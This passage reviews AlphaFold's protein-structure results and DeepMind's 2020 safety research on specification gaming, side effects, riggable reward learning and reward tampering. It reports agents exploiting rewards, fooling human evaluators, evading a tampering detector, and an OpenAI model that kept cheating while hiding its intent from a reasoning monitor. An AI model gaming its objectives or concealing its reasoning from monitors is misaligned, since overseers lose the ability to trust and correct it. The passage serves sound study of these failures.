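Researchers have since used AlphaFold on a much larger scale to prepare for future pandemics. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues modelled proteins and pairs of proteins from 2,812 viral proteomes (a proteome is the full set of proteins a virus makes). They sorted the places where paired proteins meet into 1,598 groups, of which 471 resembled no known structure. The main reason to trust the models of pairs in those 471 groups is AlphaFold's own confidence score.

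### Whether the problem was solved

DeepMind called AlphaFold a solution to a "50-year-old grand challenge". In a 2020 CASP press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research*, the organiser Andriy Kryshtafovych said the problem was "largely solved for single proteins". In their 2021 overview, the organisers limited the claim to "single, ordered, proteins", which leaves out proteins without a fixed shape.

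Within those limits the claim is well supported, partly because some of AlphaFold's apparent errors were errors in the experiments. One of its lowest scores was on a protein whose structure came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). AlphaFold's model fitted the NMR data better than the published structure did, and its score rose to 89 after researchers reanalysed the data. CASP14 models also helped laboratories solve three difficult crystal structures, which models that were only superficially right would probably not have done. Other errors were real, such as AlphaFold 2's score of about 50 on part of a bacterial flagellum whose shape depends heavily on neighbouring copies of the same protein.

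Some scientists objected that predicting a structure does not explain how a protein folds. AlphaFold 2 relies on the sequences of related proteins, which a real protein does not need in order to fold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reply that accuracy on the hardest CASP14 proteins did not fall when fewer related sequences were available. In the larger test in the *Nature* paper, however, accuracy dropped substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences. When the DeepMind team removed two large databases of sequences, mostly from environmental samples, the mean CASP14 score fell by 6.1 points, and the scores for a few proteins fell by more than 20.

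Newer, general-purpose AI coding agents share this dependence on databases. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) reports that they predicted structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, and much worse without it. The agents were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts, a task AlphaFold 2 did well.

The organisers also argue that a protein needs no special folding pathway, because its energy falls steadily as it folds, which guides it to the final shape. They point out that many designed proteins fold correctly even though nobody designed a pathway for them. This is a good answer to the claim that any solution must include a pathway, but AlphaFold 2 still does not explain how proteins fold. The network's intermediate shapes are steps in a calculation that starts with every residue at the same point, which no real protein does.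 The objection therefore stands, though it concerns a different question from the one CASP tests. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker, and their half was for predicting protein structures.

### Complexes and moving proteins

A more practical objection was that most proteins work with other molecules, and many change shape. CASP14 brought little progress on complexes of several proteins, but accuracy rose greatly in 2022, when teams at CASP15 adapted AlphaFold's methods to complexes. In 2024 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced AlphaFold 3, which also models DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

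The gains then slowed. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) review CASP16, held in 2024, and find AlphaFold 3 only modestly better than AlphaFold 2 overall. Results varied greatly with the task:

| Task at CASP16 | Result |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Probably near the limit set by experimental error; most of the weaker results were for large proteins |
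| Protein complexes | Much better than in 2020, with room for improvement |
| Antibodies and similar molecules bound to their targets | Best group still did poorly on three of eight |
| Drug-like molecules bound to proteins | About half of AlphaFold 3's predictions accurate enough for a chemist to use |
| RNA | Poor unless a related structure was known |
| Molecules with several shapes | Accurate new shapes for only one of ten targets |

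*Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* calls predicting complexes an unsolved challenge, since even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy. Training data probably explain much of the pattern, because single proteins are by far the best represented in the public archive of structures and RNA structures are scarce.

The organisers designed CASP17, held in 2026, around these weaknesses. They told laboratories that a protein was probably too easy for the contest if AlphaFold 3 could already model it well, so lower average scores would not show that methods had got worse.

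The CASP17 conference opened on 30 November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects among their results. The information comes from the supercomputing centre itself and concerns rankings. Like a z-score, a ranking does not show how close the predictions came to experiment, so it is still unclear from this report whether anyone has overcome the problems with immune complexes.

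### Publication and access

The way DeepMind released its work also caused controversy. CASP expects conference speakers to describe their methods in as much detail as a published paper, but DeepMind did not do so in December 2020. Other researchers could see that AlphaFold 2 worked but could not use it or check how it worked. The organisers thought the delay might not matter much. Other groups had overtaken the first AlphaFold within two years of the 2018 conference, even though DeepMind had given few details there and released no code.

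DeepMind published the full method in July 2021 and released the code. By then Baker's group had reported similar accuracy with its own deep learning method, which supports the organisers' view. A week after DeepMind's paper, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) described predictions for almost all human proteins in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. Experiments had covered only 17% of the residues in those proteins. DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory put the predictions in a free database, which they extended to nearly all catalogued proteins in July 2022.

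Within eight months, the objection no longer applied to AlphaFold 2. It applied again to AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind published in May 2024 without the code. DeepMind released the code that November, but limited the trained network to non-commercial use. Openly available alternatives have continued to appear. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports on an open-source atlas of predictions, made with a program called ESMFold2, that goes well beyond the AlphaFold database.

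## Specifying what an agent should do: the safety research of 2020

Agent57, MuZero and AlphaFold 2 all had clear targets: a game score, a win, or a protein structure already determined by experiment. Most tasks people want a machine to do have no such target, so a designer has to write one, and the agent pursues it as written. In 2020 DeepMind's safety team studied what happens when the written target differs from what the designer meant.

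### The post on specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post that DeepMind published on 21 April, describes the problem of satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving the intended result. The team had collected about 60 cases, many of them from other laboratories.

In one case, a robot arm had to learn to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for getting the bottom face of the red block high off the floor, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. One of the post's authors later explained that the reward was a fixed amount for raising that face above 3 centimetres, so lifting the upturned block higher would not have increased it.

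Whether exploiting a loophole counts as a failure depends on what the researcher wants. Someone who uses Atari games to test a learning algorithm wants to know how well it finds high scores, so finding a loophole is a sign that it searches well. Someone who wants a robot to stack blocks has no use for one that finds a loophole instead. The same kind of search produced AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised experts and helped to win the game. Krakovna and colleagues put unwanted loopholes and inventive solutions like move 37 at opposite ends of a spectrum, and say they have no objective way to divide it.

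Better algorithms therefore make exact specification more important. A weak algorithm may miss the loophole and settle for something close to the intended behaviour, while a strong one may find an intricate solution that nobody thought to rule out. The post supports this with examples but no measurements. A collection of failures cannot show how often they happen, because it leaves out the tasks that went as planned.

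### How objectives go wrong

One cause is a badly chosen shaping reward, a small reward for progress towards a goal. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to race a boat in the game Coast Runners and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. The boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again.

Suppose, for example, that finishing the race is worth 100 points and each of the course's ten blocks is worth 5. A boat that completes the course scores 150. Three of the blocks lie on a small loop that takes ten seconds to lap, and they reappear after each lap. In a five-minute race, a circling boat completes 30 laps and scores 450, so the agent has found the best policy for the reward it was given.

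Potential-based shaping removes this gain. The designer assigns each position s a potential Φ(s) and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. For simplicity, suppose γ is 1 and Φ rises by 5 at each block, from 0 at the start to 50 just before the finish. The boat now gains 5 for passing a block's position going forward and loses 5 for passing it going back, so a full lap adds nothing. The designer also sets Φ to 0 once the race is over, which cancels any remaining shaping reward. The boat's total reward is then exactly 100 for finishing and 0 for circling.

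The same cancellation happens for any γ. The shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting position, whatever the agent does. They can speed up learning, because the boat gets an early signal to go forward, but they cannot change which policy is best. They also cannot correct a mistake in the reward for the final outcome.

Such mistakes are easy to make. A full description of the Lego task would require the red block's bottom face to be high, its top face to be above its bottom face, and the block to line up with the blue one. Leaving out any of these conditions creates a loophole.

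A designer can train a model of the reward on people's judgements instead of writing the conditions down, since people can often recognise a good result more easily than define one. But people can misjudge results, as in one experiment where a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the human evaluator thought it was grasping the object. Further feedback can correct such behaviour if someone notices it.

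Other cases come from bugs in simulators. A simulated robot learning to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Designers also make false assumptions about the real world. A system for directing traffic might exploit a security flaw in the road network's software that the system's designers did not know about.

The last cause is reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes or supplies its reward. A reward function has to exist somewhere physical, such as a computer's memory or a user's head. The traffic system could score well by giving good directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach.

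Several readers who already worked on AI safety found the post clear but said little in it was new to them. One asked why its authors treated capturing the task, avoiding false assumptions and preventing tampering as separate problems, since a reward that captured the task perfectly might seem to solve all three. An author replied that the post was an introduction for machine-learning researchers, especially those in reinforcement learning, and was not meant to offer new concepts. The author added that even a perfect description of the task would need a sound implementation that the agent could not alter. This is a fair answer for an introductory post, and the team's new ideas were in its technical papers.

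### Penalising side effects

A designer who asks a robot to carry a box across a room probably won't think to add that it should not break a vase on the way. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) tried to generate penalties for side effects like this automatically. They reasoned that a side effect matters because it prevents something people may want later, so they gave the agent an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable.

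If a future task takes N steps to complete from the current state, its value is γᴺ. With γ at 0.99, the task of putting flowers in a vase is worth about 0.90 if it takes ten steps. If the agent breaks the vase, the task becomes impossible and its value drops to 0. The extra reward averages these values over all possible future tasks, and a weight sets how much it counts relative to the current task.

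This can give the agent a reason to interfere with people. If a person is about to eat some sushi, every future task that involves the sushi will soon become impossible, so the agent can gain by taking it away. To prevent this, the researchers compared the agent with a baseline, such as doing nothing. When outcomes involve no chance, the agent's reward for each future task is the smaller of two values, one from the agent's state and one from the baseline state. The person eats the sushi in the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by saving it.

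The team tested the method in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares. The table gives the average number of times per episode that each agent interfered with the sushi or, in the other worlds, caused a side effect.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
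| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the ability to return to the start worked only in the vase world. In the box and coin worlds, the task itself makes the starting state unreachable. The agent loses that reward whatever it does, so it has no reason to avoid further damage, such as pushing boxes into corners.

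The exact version of the new method made no errors, but it ran out of memory in the world with three coins. The neural network that replaced it still caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. The method also needs a sensible baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues assumed. Doing nothing is a reasonable baseline for a robot in a room, but not for a system already driving a car.

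### Learning a reward while acting on it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), by Armstrong at Oxford with Leike and two others at DeepMind, examined agents that learn what people want while acting on it. Its example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine, minus 0.1 for each step. The child can ask either parent or go straight into either career.

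Suppose both parents would say "doctor". Until the agent asks, it treats the two careers as equally likely to be right, so banking has an expected value of 5, half of its full value of 10. By the agent's own estimate, going straight to banking scores 4.9, while asking the nearer parent and then becoming a doctor scores only 0.7. The agent therefore learns not to ask, which scores −0.1 by the true reward, even though it has enough experience to predict the answer.

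Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's actions can push the expected result towards a reward that is easier to earn. They proved that, if the rewards are suitably relabelled, an agent with a riggable process can choose a policy that is certain to be worse by every reward it is considering. To prevent this, they define the reward by what people would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default policy, because the agent's actions cannot change that answer. In the example, the corrected agent went straight to medicine and scored 0.9.

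The remedy has a major drawback. The paper concedes that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs, but human feedback is appealing in large part because it lets people correct mistakes as they appear. A designer who gives that up has to decide in advance much of what the feedback was supposed to supply.

### Tampering and decoupled approval

Researchers could not study reward tampering in ordinary simulators, because these send the reward through a channel that the agent cannot touch. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built REALab, a three-dimensional world without such a channel. It stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw like any other object.

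The companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), tested a remedy there. A supervisor scores actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, and the agent tries only to choose the action with the highest immediate score. At each step the agent draws two actions from its policy independently. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

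Suppose the agent chooses equally often between collecting an apple and pushing a block. The supervisor scores the apple at 1 and the push at 0, but pushing the block adds 10 to whatever score the agent reads. An ordinary agent reads 1 for the apple and 10 for the push, so it learns to push. With decoupling, the agent pushes the block on half of all steps, regardless of which action it asks the supervisor to score. This adds an average of 5 to both readings, so the apple averages 6 and the push averages 5, and the apple still scores 1 higher.

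The main test was a room of small apples worth 1 point each, with a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. The base agent was R2D2, the older DeepMind program that the Agent57 researchers had also used for comparison. These are the results for standard reinforcement learning and for the more successful of two approval methods:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
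| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval itself. An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't cross a room to tamper later, although it will throw a block within reach. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, and the last 6% matches the rate for an agent that gains nothing from moving the blocks.

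The result depends on two generous assumptions. The supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards, so it could already do the task. The proof also requires that tampering change the scores of all actions equally, so it would not cover an assistant that persuaded its user to approve of one particular action.

Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering, and it caught every case when tested on a standard agent it had not seen before. They then penalised a new agent whenever the detector fired. This agent took longer to start tampering, but it eventually learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. This supports the April post's claim that stronger optimisation finds loopholes that weaker optimisation misses.

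### The team

Nine people signed the April post: DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Tom Everitt, Zac Kenton, Victoria Krakovna, Ramana Kumar, Jan Leike, Vladimir Mikulik, Matthew Rahtz and Jonathan Uesato. Richard Ngo, Laurent Orseau and Miljan Martic also contributed to the papers, bringing the total to twelve DeepMind researchers, or about 1% of the staff. This is only a rough guide to the team's size, because some co-authors may have belonged to other teams and some members may have published nothing that year. DeepMind also had researchers working on the reliability of neural networks.

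Leike left DeepMind in June 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021, according to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*. He had helped develop the method of learning rewards from human preferences, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published together in 2017.

Rohin Shah joined DeepMind from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI announced on 15 July 2020 that he had accepted the job and would start after finishing his doctorate (CHAI, 2020). By 1 January 2021 he was on the technical artificial general intelligence safety team (CHAI, *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation*, 2021). He had moved into AI safety in the fourth year of his doctorate, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important (CHAI, *Rohin Shah*).

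Shah's dissertation took a different approach to side effects. An AI system can learn something about what people want by looking at the world, because people have already arranged it to suit themselves. Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL that vases are fragile, so an unbroken one on a table suggests that somebody wants it whole. Krakovna's team discussed this method in its side-effects paper and thanked Shah for comments on drafts.

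Some of Shah's other early work concerned tasks that have no reward function. He helped create BASALT, a 2021 competition in the video game Minecraft. Entrants received only a plain description of each task, such as making a waterfall and taking a picture of it, and could train their agents with any kind of human feedback. The winning team combined learning with a lot of hand-written code and more than 80,000 labelled images. A team with a more general learning method finished close behind.

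### Whether the programme was too small

About a dozen researchers was a small team for a company trying to build artificial general intelligence. The team's size is only weak evidence that DeepMind neglected safety, because its agents in 2020 acted mostly in simulators, where a misspecified reward did little harm.

The test environments are easier to criticise. The parent-advice experiment used a grid of twelve squares. The remedies relied on things that are available in a small simulation but usually not in the real world, such as a list of every possible state, an obvious way of doing nothing, or a supervisor who already knows how to do the task. None of these papers studied language models such as GPT-3.

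The argument for toy environments is that researchers know the right answer. In a gridworld, they can count every broken vase and trace it to a particular feature of the reward, which is rarely possible in a complicated system. On balance, the criticism applies much more strongly to the team's remedies than to its diagnoses. A remedy that works on a grid of twelve squares may fail elsewhere, but an incentive that appears in such a simple world is likely to appear in larger ones too.

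### Specification gaming since 2020

The diagnoses have remained relevant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published by Google DeepMind in April 2025 with Shah as lead author, treats specification gaming as one of two main ways an AI system can come to pursue the wrong goal. The other is learning a goal that fits the training examples but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations. The paper proposes using AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone. It also proposes monitoring and restricting models in case training fails, which the 2020 papers had not attempted.

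The team's research subjects also changed. Victoria Krakovna's MATS page lists specification gaming and side effects as past research, and describes current work on whether models deceive their overseers. Rohin Shah's 2025 posts on GreaterWrong include work on Google's Gemini models and on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. One idea from decoupled approval was applied to language models. In 2025, Shah and colleagues reported that a model was less likely to learn multi-step reward-gaming strategies when it looked only one step ahead and a supervisor judged the long-term consequences.

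*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) reports a failure much like that of the tampering detector. The researchers penalised a model in training when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped stating the intention, so they advised developers not to put strong optimisation pressure on a model's written reasoning.

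Researchers disagree about how hard the remaining problem is. Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that he expects to see problems coming, and that researchers can already make progress on overseeing systems more capable than people. Wiblin objected that success with current models is not strong evidence about such systems. The OpenAI result partly supports both views. The researchers noticed the problem, but the penalty had made the model's reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour, and people will rely more on this kind of evidence as they become less able to check the work themselves.
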